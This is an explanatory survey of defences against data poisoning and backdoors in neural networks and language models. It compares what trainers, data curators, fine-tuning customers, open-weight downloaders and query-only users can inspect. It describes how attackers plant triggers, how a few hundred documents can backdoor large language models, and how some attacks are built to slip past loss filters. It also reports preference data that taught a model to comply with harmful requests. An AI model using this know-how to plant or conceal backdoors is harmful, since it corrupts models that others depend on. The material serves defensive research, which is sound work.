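# What access poisoning detection needs, from full control of training to queries alone

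## Poisoned data and what each defender can see

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model later misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes this from model poisoning, where the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. It also classifies poisoning attacks by their aim. Some make the model worse at everything, while others change its answer on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a patch of pixels, a style of writing or a topic.

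An attack that makes a model worse at everything is usually easy to detect, because anyone who tracks the model's accuracy will notice the drop. Backdoors are harder to detect because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the model still gets normal scores. This is probably why the literature on countering backdoors is, as NIST notes, vast compared with that on other kinds of poisoning.

### How an attacker poisons a dataset

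*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes the earliest backdoor attack, a 2017 attack on a network that reads handwritten digits. The attackers stamped a small pixel pattern on some training images and gave those images a false label, so that a stamped 7 was labelled as a 1. Because the pattern was the only feature that predicted the false label, the network learned to associate the two. With a tenth of the training set poisoned, the network gave the attackers' label to more than 99% of stamped test images, while its accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.17%.

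In changed-label poisoning (also called "dirty-label" or "corrupted-label"), a person who looks through the data can see that a 7 has been labelled as a 1. In correct-label poisoning (also called "clean-label"), the attacker leaves the labels alone and puts the trigger on examples that already belong to the target class, here genuine 1s. This typically takes more poisoned examples, but it suits cases where the attacker doesn't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware classifiers, where anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures then supply the label. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that most of the attacks used to test those defences change the labels, so defences have been tested much less against correct-label poisoning.

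The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of training examples. This figure can be misleading for correct-label attacks, because all the poison is in one class. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 equal classes, an attacker who poisons every picture in one class reaches the maximum poison rate, which is 1% overall and 100% within the class. Guo and colleagues therefore define a separate rate for each class, which is the relevant rate for a detector that works class by class.

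For large language models, the overall poison rate may be the wrong thing to watch. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The most common poison rates in the papers that Abad and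 colleagues reviewed are 1% and 5%. The comparison is rough because those rates count examples rather than tokens, but the gap would be several thousandfold under any reasonable conversion. Good results at 5% therefore don't show that a detector can find 250 documents in a pretraining corpus.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. This is easy to count for a classifier. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class, because the model should give them that label anyway. For text, researchers have to decide what counts as success. Souly and colleagues could not use a success rate for a backdoor that produces gibberish, so they measured how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. For a backdoor that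 switches the model from English to German, they could count the switches. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It used a keyword search to detect refusals across 99 triggered requests and counted the rest as successes. Each request therefore changes the result by about one percentage point, and a refusal that contained none of the keywords would count as a success for the attacker.

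A defender in the field cannot obtain any of these figures, because measuring attack success requires the trigger, which the defender lacks. Guessing a similar trigger may not help either. When Souly and colleagues tried triggers that looked like the real one, their backdoored models mostly behaved normally.

### One example, two labels

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is that layer's activation. The last layer turns the previous layer's activation into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Each answer's probability is *e* raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these powers over all answers.

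Suppose a model has two classes, A and B. For some input, the activation just before the last layer is (1, 2), and the last layer's weights are (0, 1) for A and (2, −1) for B. The logits are then 0×1 + 1×2 = 2 for A and 2×1 − 1×2 = 0 for B. The probability of A is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88, which leaves 0.12 for B.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the label in the training data. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. If the model gives A a probability of 0.88 and B a probability of 0.12, the loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13 when the label is A. If a poisoner has labeled the same input B, the loss is −ln 0.12 = 2.12.

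Training changes the weights using the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The gradient at the logits is the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the label's entry. Multiplying this by the activation gives the gradient for the last layer's weights.

| | Label in the data: A | Label in the data: B |
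|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Logits for A and B | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Loss | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Gradient at the logits | (−0.12, 0.12) | (0.88, −0.88) |
| Gradient for A's weights | (−0.12, −0.24) | (0.88, 1.76) |
| Gradient for B's weights | (0.12, 0.24) | (−0.88, −1.76) |

The false label doesn't change the activation or the logits, since both depend only on the input. It changes the loss and with it the gradient, which now points the opposite way and is 7.4 times as long. A detector that uses losses or gradients can therefore detect a mislabelled example directly. One that uses activations needs the label as well, for instance to compare each example with others that carry the same label. Correct-label poison can be harder to detect from the loss, because its label suits the input and its loss may be as low as the 0.13 in the left-hand column.

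A user who sends in the same input and gets back only the answer "A" learns that A's logit is larger than B's, but not by how much, since logits of (2, 0), (0.01, 0) and (9, 0) would all produce that answer. If the user also has the training label, they can bound the loss. With two classes, the loss is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the label matches the answer and above 0.69 when it does not. If the service also returns A's probability, 0.88, the user can work out the gap between the logits and the loss under either label. They still can't compute the gradient for the weights, because that requires the activation, which they can't see.

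Language models work the same way but with many more classes, one for each token in the vocabulary. The loss on a training example is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the desired response, as Iwahana and colleagues write it.

### What can be recomputed and what is lost

Every number in the table is computed from only the model's weights and the labelled example. Anyone who has both can compute the example's activation, loss and gradient at any time, without the trainer's help or permission.

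The finished weights don't show how training reached them. One training step on the earlier input that a poisoner labelled B, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the logits from (2, 0) to about (1.56, 0.44) and lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.40. After many more steps, the logits might be (0, 4), with a loss of 0.02. Someone who computes the loss from the finished weights will get 0.02, and will get much the same for thousands of clean examples. They can't recover the earlier loss of 2.13, the speed at which the loss fell, the order in which the model learned its examples, or the gradient each example produced at the step where training used it, unless the trainer recorded them.

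Two backdoored models can have similar attack success rates even though they were trained on different data. Souly and colleagues planted the English-to-German backdoor using several mixtures of poisoned and clean data, and each mixture brought the attack success rate close to 100%. When they continued training on clean text only, the backdoors faded at different speeds, and one whose success rate dropped faster at first ended up with a higher rate than another after 3,000 steps. The mixtures had therefore affected the weights in ways that the initial success rate did not measure. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures, so they did not draw a general rule from this.

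Trainers can keep a record of the training path by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points in training. The open Pythia models come with intermediate checkpoints, the complete code and the internal state of the training algorithm. Souly and colleagues used these to resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from the halfway point with their own poisoned batches. A defender could use the same material to compute the loss of a suspect example at each checkpoint. To see what happened between two checkpoints, the defender would have to rerun that part of the training.

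A defender who has no record of the original training can create a new one by training another model on the same data and recording everything, given enough computing power. The new model's history may differ from the original's, but this hardly matters if the question is whether the data contains poison, because any model that reacts to the poison will do. A defender who has the finished model but not the training data cannot use this method.

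A defender who has the weights but not the training data can compute the activations, loss and gradient for any input they supply. However, the inputs that would reveal the poisoning are the ones containing the trigger, and those were in the training set.

### Five defenders

In Guo and colleagues' description, Eve is the attacker, Alice trains the model and Bob uses it. If Alice is honest and Eve has only poisoned her data, Alice can search that data for the poison before or after training. If Bob has hired Eve to train the model, nobody honest sees the data, and Bob can examine only the finished model and the inputs it receives. Iwahana and colleagues similarly distinguish a defender who trains a model from one who receives a trained model, for example from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

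Two other kinds of defender matter in practice. Some collect or filter data but never train a model on it, and others send their data to a company that trains a model for them and keeps the weights.

| Defender | Training data | Weights | Training path | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if recorded; can also train again | Yes, including logits |
| Data curator | Yes | No, apart from those of a surrogate model | Only a surrogate's | Only if someone offers access to the model |
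| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Their own examples, not the base model's data | No | Summary figures and sometimes checkpoints to query | Text, sometimes probabilities |
| Downloader of open weights | Usually not | Yes | Rarely (Pythia is an exception) | Yes, including logits |
| Query-only user | No | No | No | Labels, probabilities or text, as the provider chooses |

Fine-tuning customers have an existing model trained further on a smaller set of examples. Unlike most people who download a model, they know exactly which examples went into this training. But Abad and colleagues point out that customers of such services cannot control or inspect the resulting model and have to use it as it is. Providers report little about it. OpenAI lets its fine-tuning customers list checkpoints and send training metrics to an outside dashboard, and its metrics include loss and accuracy over the whole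 validation set, the examples held back for testing. Core42's *fine tuning api reference*, the documentation of a cloud provider, includes a sample record for the checkpoint at step 2,000, with one validation loss, 0.134, and one mean token accuracy, 0.874.

Such averages are nearly useless for finding a single bad example. If one of 1,000 examples with a loss of 0.13 each is replaced by an example with a loss of 2.13, the mean rises by only 0.002. The poison is also in the training file, and the validation set may not contain it. The checkpoint's separate model name may be more useful, because it suggests that the customer can query the half-trained model as well as the finished one, and so see a few points of the training path through the model's outputs.

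OpenAI is ending this kind of access. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep answering queries until OpenAI retires their base models. Customers will still have their training examples, but they will no longer be able to remove a suspect one and retrain on the same service.

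Most methods also need some data that the defender can trust, which the table does not include as a column. Abad and colleagues assume that every defender they consider, including one who can only send queries, has a clean set of held-out examples, and they describe this assumption as standard in the literature. It is a modest requirement for an image classifier, but it is less clear what a representative clean set would contain for a general-purpose language model.

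### White-box, black-box and where the research has gone

Researchers usually describe access as "white-box" or "black-box", but they disagree on what either term means. For Guo and colleagues, a white-box defender has the model's weights and activations, and a black-box defender sees only inputs and outputs. Abad and colleagues define "black-box" the same way, but their white-box defender must also have the training data and know the whole training procedure. They call everything in between "gray-box", such as a defender with weights and no data. NIST's definitions are nearly the same as theirs but describe attackers. A person who downloads an open model is therefore a white-box defender under Guo and colleagues' 2021 definition and a gray-box defender under Abad and colleagues' 2025 definition.

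"Black-box" can also describe the attacker's access rather than the defender's. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) place *PSBD*, their method for finding poisoned training images, "within a black-box context" because the attacker has no insight into the training process. Their defender has full control over training and may use any architecture and training strategy on the suspect data. Both usages are reasonable, but someone who can only query a model and searches the literature for black-box defences will find a method that begins by training a network. It is safer to check which columns of the table each method needs.

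Abad and colleagues' count of defences shows which defenders researchers have had in mind. It covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, all but two from nine leading security and AI conferences. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it. Fewer than 5% act before training or combine stages, and fewer than 1% cover all stages.

These shares show where researchers have worked, not which defences succeed. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. The review defines an after-training defender as someone who took no part in training but can analyse and modify the finished model. This includes someone who downloads the model but excludes someone who can only query it, though some methods in this group need only inputs and outputs.

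Abad and colleagues argue that the emphasis on finished models is a mistake because it neglects earlier stages, where they think defence is more effective. That is a fair criticism for a trainer, but a downloader can't act at those stages, and they concede that defences applied before training are impractical for someone without access to the data. The research helps data curators least, because they work only before training and less than 5% of the 183 papers, nine at most, cover defences for that stage. Apart from auxiliary models, the resource those defences use most is a supply of known poisoned examples, which a curator who has yet to find any does not have.

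## Detection from activations

In 2018, two research groups published methods for finding poisoned training examples from a network's activations. Neither method needs known poison or a trusted clean set, but both need a model that has learned the backdoor. For example, an attacker might alter one pixel in pictures of trucks and label them "deer". An untrained network treats that pixel like any other, but a network that has learned to answer "deer" whenever the altered pixel appears has to represent it somewhere in its layers, so its activations for the poisoned trucks should differ from those for real deer. Researchers now use both methods mostly as baselines for newer ones.

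### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network gives poisoned and genuine examples the same answer for different reasons. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the network and keep the activation of the last hidden layer.
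3. Group the activations by class and compress each one to ten numbers.
4. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that keeps each point close to the centre of its cluster.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison. If so, remove it and retrain, or correct its labels and continue training.

With 10% of each class poisoned in MNIST's handwritten digits, clustering the activations separated poison from clean data with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs, where the poison was stop signs with a sticky note and the label "speed limit". It also made none on film reviews, where Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one varied class hardly changed the results. However, these poison rates are high.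 On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a backdoor with 10% or less of the class poisoned.

The fifth step is necessary because, as Guo and colleagues point out, k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contains poison. Chen and colleagues' most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the examples in it. If the new network mostly gives those examples a label other than the one in the data, they are probably poison, and the new label shows their original class.

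A test that needs less computation compares the clusters' sizes. Classes with 15% poison usually split 15/85, while clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30. Another test measures how well two clusters fit the data, but the traffic-warning class scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

Training the network further on the relabelled examples was quicker than training it from scratch. On MNIST, it took 14 passes through those examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset.

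### Scoring along one direction

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also trains a network on the suspect data and takes one layer's activations class by class, but it scores each example instead of forming clusters. It subtracts the class's mean activation from each activation in the class, then finds the direction along which the centered activations vary most, called the top singular vector. An example's score is the square of its position along that direction. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, then removes 1.5 times that many, highest scores first, and trains a new network on the rest.

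Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class, equal to 5% or 10% of its size. In one attack, they added 250 pictures of planes with an altered pixel and the label "bird", which made the network classify 74.2% of planes with that alteration as birds. The method missed 57 of the 250, but after retraining the error rate was only 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. With 500 poisoned planes, the method missed seven. In most of the other attacks they list, it missed ten or fewer.

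The method also discards a lot of clean data. At the 5% setting, the published algorithm removes 375 pictures from every class, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Removing them didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but it could matter more for a dataset with few examples of each class.

### Why rare poison is hard to find

Suppose a class has 95 clean examples near 0 on one axis and 5 poisoned examples at 4. The mean is 0.2. Each example's score is its squared deviation from the mean, which is about 0.04 for a clean example and 3.8² ≈ 14.4 for a poisoned one. The poison is easy to find if the defender looks along this axis.

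The top singular vector points along this axis only if the variance along it is larger than in any other direction. If a share *ε* of the examples is poisoned and the two groups' means are a distance *Δ* apart, the poison adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*Δ*² to the variance. With *ε* = 0.05 and *Δ* = 4, that is 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76. Suppose both clean and poisoned examples also vary along a second axis, with a variance of 0.3, because some of the deer are in snow and others in grass. Since 0.76 is more than 0.3, the method picks the first axis and finds the poison.

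If only 0.5% of the examples are poisoned, the added variance is 0.005 × 0.995 × 16 = 0.08. The method then picks the second axis, where poisoned examples look like any others, and removes the examples of deer in unusual surroundings.

Clustering fails here for much the same reason. K-means aims to split the data in the way that most reduces the variance within clusters. Separating the poison would reduce it by 0.08, but cutting a bell-shaped cloud in half along the second axis reduces it by about 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.19. K-means will therefore produce two clusters of roughly equal size, which is a sign of clean data under the size test.

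Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if *Δ*² is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. To meet this condition, the means must be about 11*σ* apart at a 5% poison rate and about 35*σ* apart at 0.5%. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constants, and poison that doesn't meet the condition may still be detectable. But the required distance grows as the poison gets rarer, which is a problem because 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model.

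### What the defender has to supply

Both methods need the training examples, their labels and a network trained on them whose activations the defender can read. This doesn't have to be the network that will be deployed. The open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes both methods in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module, and both require the same three arguments: `classifier` (any suitable network), `x_train` (the examples) and `y_train` (the labels).

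A data curator can therefore train a surrogate model and use its activations. So can a customer of a fine-tuning service who has enough computing power to train an open model on the same file. The surrogate has to learn the backdoor for this to work, so one that is too small or too briefly trained may give a clean result on poisoned data. Someone who downloads a model without its training data can't use either method, although other activation checks exist for finished models.

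The library's default settings also need care. Its spectral-signature function assumes that 33% of the data is poisoned and multiplies this by 1.5, so a user who keeps the defaults would discard about half of every class under Tran and colleagues' rule. One clustering option treats the smaller cluster as poison, so it will flag clean examples in every clean class.

### Robust statistics and weaker signals

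An attacker who knows these methods can make the poisoned activations less distinct, for example by using fewer poisoned examples or several triggers, so that no single direction separates all the poison from the clean data. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by searching for poison in directions where clean data varies little.

They first rescale the activations so that clean data has the same variance in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example above, suppose the clean points near 0 have a variance of 0.01 on the first axis. Whitening divides positions on that axis by 0.1, the square root of 0.01, which moves the poison from 4 to 40. Even at a 0.5% poison rate, the poison now adds a variance of about 8, while the clean data's variance is 1 on both axes, so the top direction again separates the poison.

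The defender needs the clean data's variance but doesn't know which examples are clean. Whitening with the variance of the whole class would give every direction a variance of 1, including the poison's, so no direction would stand out. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which compute a mean and covariance that a few bad examples can't shift far. In a test with three triggers and 125 poisoned pictures, the method found none of the poisoned pictures without whitening, 37 with ordinary whitening and 123 with robust whitening.

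Robust estimation needs a lot of data. The CIFAR-10 activations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only 5,000 clean examples, so Hayase and colleagues first reduced the number of dimensions, using an automatic rule to choose how many to keep. They then scored each example by combining its overall distance from the centre with its position along the top directions.

This table gives the attack success rate after each defence and retraining.

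| Poison added to one class | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pictures, one pixel | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 125 pictures, one pixel | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 500 pictures, three different pixels | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| 500 pictures, a faint wave pattern | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

In the second row, both older defences made the attack stronger. Hayase and colleagues explain that spectral signatures removed clean pictures and left the poison, which raised the poison rate. The clustering column may understate how well that defence works. Hayase and colleagues chose the cluster for the defence but removed only a fixed number of random examples from it, whereas Chen and colleagues would remove the whole cluster.

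SPECTRE also found every poisoned picture in nine tests of correct-label attacks. With 62 poisoned pictures in the class, spectral signatures found none.

These results are much better than those of the 2018 methods, but the attackers in these tests weren't trying to evade SPECTRE itself. The defender still has to estimate the poison rate. The rate tested was also high: 62 pictures in a class of 5,000 is 1.2%, far above the rates that matter for pretraining a language model.

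How well spectral signatures work also depends on their settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models that write summaries of code. The usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poison, the attack still worked every time after the defence was run with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. To find the better settings, they retrained a model for each and measured attack success, which requires the trigger. Earlier researchers had chosen settings by the share of poison removed, but this was only weakly related to whether the backdoor survived.

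### Choosing a direction in advance

A language model's training text usually has no classes, so there is no obvious group to compare a suspect example with. Newer filters instead start with a direction in activation space that represents some unwanted behaviour, and measure how far each training example's activations lie along it.

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are directions of this kind for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describe them as a way to predict and reduce personality changes during fine-tuning, and report a strong correlation between how far training data lies along a persona vector and how the model's behaviour then changes.

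Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, built a similar filter and compared it with a model that reviews the text. They designed it for data that nobody had tampered with, because fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

They took 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complied and one that refused. They subtracted the mean activation for the refusals from the mean for the compliant answers to get a "compliance" direction. For each training example, they measured how much further along this direction the response in the data lies than the model's own response would. To save time, they estimated where the model's own response would lie from its activation at the end of the prompt. This happens before fine-tuning, so the defender needs the original model's weights but doesn't have to train on the suspect data.

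For text review, they used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked most or least risky in two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful answers to DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
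| None (original model) | 12.75% | 12.75% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.75% | 37.00% |
| Riskiest 1,000 by Llama Guard | 43.75% | 82.50% |
| Riskiest 1,000 by DataShield | 63.75% | 91.00% |
| Safest 1,000 by Llama Guard | 18.75% | 66.75% |
| Safest 1,000 by DataShield | 1.50% | 2.00% |

Text review found many damaging examples in Dolly, but the examples it ranked as safest were also much more damaging than a random sample. An answer can be harmless to read and still teach a model to comply, and Zhang and colleagues' filter, DataShield, was much better at identifying such answers. Its advantage in finding the riskiest examples was less consistent. For another model, Qwen 2.5, the riskiest Alpaca examples led to harmful answers 45.5% of the time with DataShield's ranking and 44.25% with Llama Guard's.

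A defender would normally remove the riskiest examples and train on the rest, which gives more modest results. Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples before fine-tuning Llama 3.1, which reduced harmful answers from 61.75% to 32.5%, compared with 11% for the original model. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), an earlier method that also compares activations, reduced the rate to 39.5%. It chooses which layer to use by changing each layer's strength and counting how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill time".

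Before training, the model hasn't learned a backdoor's trigger, so the trigger won't stand out in its activations. A filter that runs at this stage can respond only to what the poisoned example teaches. If it uses a compliance direction, it might catch poison that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, but there is little reason to expect it to catch poison that makes a model write gibberish or switch to German.

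Xiao and Aranguri's own method doesn't require the defender to name the behaviour first. They studied OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers published its training data and checkpoints. One stage of its training, direct preference optimisation, used examples that each contained a preferred response and a rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri computed the difference between the activations for these two responses. They also gave test prompts to the model before and after this stage and computed the difference between the activations for its old and new answers. Clustering the similarities between the two sets of differences showed which training examples had pushed the model towards which changes.

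One cluster contained harmful requests with a formatting instruction added, such as "no more than 50 words". The model refused these requests before the preference stage but complied about 7% of the time after it, though it still refused the same requests without the instruction. In the matching training examples, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. These examples came from an automated process in which another model graded the responses, and nobody had planted them.

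To check that these examples were the cause, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 examples, removed the top 30,000 and repeated the training. The rate of harmful answers fell to 2.9%. When they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those examples instead of removing them, it fell to 1.7%. Both results were better than those from having a language model read and rank the examples, and their ranking cost about $30, compared with $500 for the language model's.

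This method would probably have more trouble with a planted backdoor. Xiao and Aranguri found the change because people often add formatting instructions, so a random sample of real user prompts included some. A random sample is unlikely to contain a secret trigger, and without the trigger, the model's answers before and after training would show no sign of the backdoor. The 2018 methods avoid this problem because they use activations from the training examples, which contain the trigger.

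## Detection from losses during training

A mislabelled example's loss can start high and end close to zero, as in the earlier worked example, so defenders have looked for poison at both extremes. An older kind of filter removes the examples with the highest loss, while Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021) looks for poison among those with the lowest.

### Removing high-loss examples

The older filter trains a model on all the data, computes each example's loss and removes the examples with the highest losses. The defender then trains again on the rest. This is a sensible way to catch accidental labelling errors, which are usually hard to fit, and it also catches poisoned examples from attackers who don't plan for it.

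Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who plan for detection. Their attacks try to raise the model's error rate rather than plant a backdoor. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of emails for training spam filters, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The study ran five common data filters separately against the same poison, and these figures are for whichever filter worked best. Each filter removed 5% of every class. One used losses, and the others looked for examples unusually far from the rest of the data.

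To get past the loss filter, the attacker first chooses a target model that makes many errors on test data but fits the clean training data nearly as well as a model trained only on clean data would. The attacker then looks for poisoned examples that pull training towards the target model and have low loss under it. If this works, the defender computes losses with a model close to the target, so the poisoned examples look normal. When Koh and colleagues left the target model out of one attack, the loss filter limited the error on the Enron dataset to 10%.

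These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Without the test data, the strongest attack still reached 19% on Enron. However, all the models were linear classifiers, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether the attacks would work as well on neural networks.

### Why networks learn backdoors early

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with nine backdoor attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of the pictures. In every case, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones during the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). For six of the attacks, the average loss on the poisoned pictures was almost zero after two epochs.

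A network can recognise a trigger from a single feature, whereas it needs many to tell birds from planes. The poisoned examples also all push the weights the same way. If 13 poisoned pictures in a training step each push a trigger-detecting weight by 1, together they push it by 13. If 13 clean pictures each push some other weight by 1 in a random direction, most of the pushes cancel, and the total is typically about √13, or 3.6. The network should therefore learn the trigger faster when there is more poison, as Li and colleagues found when they compared poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They argue that attackers can't easily slow this learning down, because a trigger that is harder to learn makes a weaker backdoor or needs more poison.

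Poison with a changed label starts with an unusually high loss, which soon becomes unusually low. Once the network has also learned the clean examples, the poison's loss no longer stands out. An ordinary labelling error has no trigger to make it easy to learn, so its loss tends to stay high for longer. Correct-label poison may never have a high loss, and it can also be slower to stand out. One of the three slower attacks was SIG, a correct-label attack that uses a faint wave pattern.

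### Widening the gap

Li and colleagues found that stopping after a few epochs and removing the examples with the lowest loss doesn't work well as a defence. Poisoned examples have a low loss on average by then, but some still have a high loss and are not removed, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures to succeed. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples have a low loss too.

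Their method therefore changes the training loss for the first 20 epochs. If *ℓ* is an example's ordinary loss and *γ* is a threshold, training minimises the average of

sign(*ℓ* − *γ*) × *ℓ*

Li and colleagues set *γ* to 0.5, the loss when the model gives the correct label a probability of 61%. An example with a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.7, so training lowers its loss as usual, while an example with a loss of 0.3 contributes −0.3, so training raises its loss. The losses of clean examples end up fluctuating around the threshold. The same rule applies to poisoned examples, but Li and colleagues explain that the loss on those examples falls too fast for the rule to keep it there.

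After 20 epochs, the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. The table shows how many of these were poisoned under BadNets, the 2017 attack that uses a fixed pixel pattern, at a poison rate of 10%.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With *γ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 89% | 100% |
| 12 classes from ImageNet (larger photographs) | 21% | 100% |

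Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 also gave 100%, though 1.5 made training less stable. Li and colleagues compared their method with activation clustering and spectral signatures on six attacks. Both older methods did well on two attacks with small, fixed triggers and poorly on the other four, most of which alter the whole picture.

### Unlearning the backdoor

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes this method and similar ones as dividing the data into a clean pool and a polluted pool. On CIFAR-10, a 10% poison rate means 5,000 poisoned pictures. With these settings, the defender isolates only 500 pictures, so at least 4,500 poisoned ones stay in the clean pool. When Li and colleagues discarded the isolated pictures and trained a new network on the rest, the attack still succeeded every time.

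They used the isolated pictures to remove the backdoor instead. They trained normally for 60 more epochs to recover accuracy, then spent the last 20 epochs minimising the average loss on the clean pool minus the average loss on the isolated pictures. This trains the network to get the isolated pictures wrong. Since all the poison links the same trigger to the same label, breaking that link for 500 pictures largely breaks it for the others. The BadNets attack's success rate fell to 3%.

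Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Averaged over fewer attacks, the rate fell to 7.3% on the traffic signs and 6.0% on the ImageNet photographs. The hardest attack to stop, which combines features of ordinary pictures instead of adding a pattern, still succeeded 29.8% of the time. The method still worked against four attacks when half the data was poison, keeping their success rates between 5% and 27%, but at 70% poison two of the four succeeded more than 60% of the time.

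Rare poison is a more realistic worry. Li and colleagues report results for the defence only down to a poisoning rate of 1%, where it did well. But they also found that four of six attacks succeeded nearly every time at 0.5%, or 250 pictures. At that rate, at least half of an isolated set of 500 pictures would be clean, and the defender would be training the network to get those wrong.

### Trapping the backdoor in a decoy

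Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also use the fact that networks learn triggers early, but don't try to sort the examples. They assume the defender has full control of training but has no trusted clean data and doesn't know whether any examples are poisoned.

Before training, the defender adds a small branch that runs alongside the main network, from the input straight to the last layer. On a 16-layer network, the branch has only two blocks, each with an attention step that highlights part of the picture. Early in training, the branch learns the trigger more readily than the main network does. The defender deletes the branch after training, which ideally removes the backdoor.

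The small branch also learns some easy clean examples, and the main network can eventually learn the trigger. To address the first problem, the model averages the two branches' predictions, giving more weight to the less certain branch. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is zero when a branch gives one label all the probability. If the small branch has an entropy of 0.1 and the main network has 0.9, the main network gets 90% of the weight, so it can also learn the example.

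Four extra loss terms deal with the second problem. Two push the branches towards different features and different predictions for each example. The other two use each branch's average features from the previous epoch to keep the small branch on its existing course and the main network away from that course. All four terms seem necessary, since the average success rate across five attacks was 0.5% with all of them but between 30% and 89% when Zhu and colleagues left out any one.

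They also compared their method with Anti-Backdoor Learning, using newer attacks and a larger network, ResNet-18. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, and its last row shows accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Decoy shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| WaNet (slightly warps the picture) | 95.8% | 19.9% | 1.9% |
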